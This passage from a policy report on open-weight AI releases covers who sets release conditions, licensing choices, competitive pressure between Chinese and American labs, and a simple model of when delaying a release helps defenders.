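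The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be suitable. They have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's most valuable methods. This range may well shrink, because each better Chinese release raises the minimum useful ability, while the level at which a model becomes dangerous rises only if defences improve. Evaluators would then face pressure to approve a model because its release was due.

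Even if each release added little to what Chinese models already offer, the additions would add up over time. The proposal therefore makes the most sense for models clearly below the dangerous level, and it would need to include an explicit right to skip a release.

### What developers choose for themselves

Developers set their own conditions for releasing weights until governments decide otherwise. Meta judged Muse Glimmer against its own framework, according to The Indian Express (2026), and OpenAI had earlier judged gpt-oss against its own, so each company chose what counted as passing. The Centre for Future Generations favours a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

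Developers also choose the licence. The Manhattan Institute counted releases with more than 20 billion parameters and found that 81 per cent of Chinese models carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. Both licences allow almost any use, so a business takes on little legal risk by adopting the model. Meta used its own, more restrictive licence for Llama but released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

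Companies tend to publish weights when they are trying to catch up. Sharma told GZERO Media that releasing weights gives a developer an ecosystem that others help build, which is especially useful to a company trying to displace an established competitor. Cheung and Wang add that openness helps Chinese developers compensate for their shortage of computing power. A company with a clear lead has more to lose by publishing. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, and Alibaba long did the same with its flagship Max models. But three days after Kimi K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish its weights.

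This pattern suggests that some laboratories might close their best models without a government order if they took the lead. It also means that competitors influence each release. Alibaba may have planned to open Qwen3.8-Max anyway, but once Moonshot promised to open a larger model, Alibaba would have had a harder time justifying a closed one to customers.

### What a delay can achieve

A developer that waits can still publish later. Suppose it waits t months, and the public loses a benefit b for each of them. If there is a probability p that the extra testing reveals a danger and prevents a harm H, waiting is worthwhile when

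p × H > b × t

H should include only the marginal harm, which other releases would not have made possible. That is why one developer's restraint may achieve little. If it delays by D months, and a competitor would publish a model with the same dangerous ability G months after the original date, the world gains only the shorter of the two periods:

time gained = min(D, G)

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was better at writing exploits, followed in August. If Moonshot had held Kimi K3 back for six months, defenders would have gained at most about five weeks against attackers seeking help with hacking. A developer with a longer lead can give defenders much more time by delaying release. A rule that applied to all developers could also give them more time, because it would delay competing models.

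Closed models' lead already provides some of this time. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might increase the lag, but most later estimates of it are shorter. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview, for instance, had about four months before GLM-5.3 came close to it in one test of exploit-writing. Early access works only if the right people get it and can ship fixes in time. Hugging Face's blocked requests in July suggest that this isn't guaranteed.

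Four to eight months may be enough to fix a browser, but many companies take longer to install the update. Amodei expects a defence against a biological threat to take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. Preparations would therefore have to begin before any developer, open or closed, has a model that can help cause such a threat.
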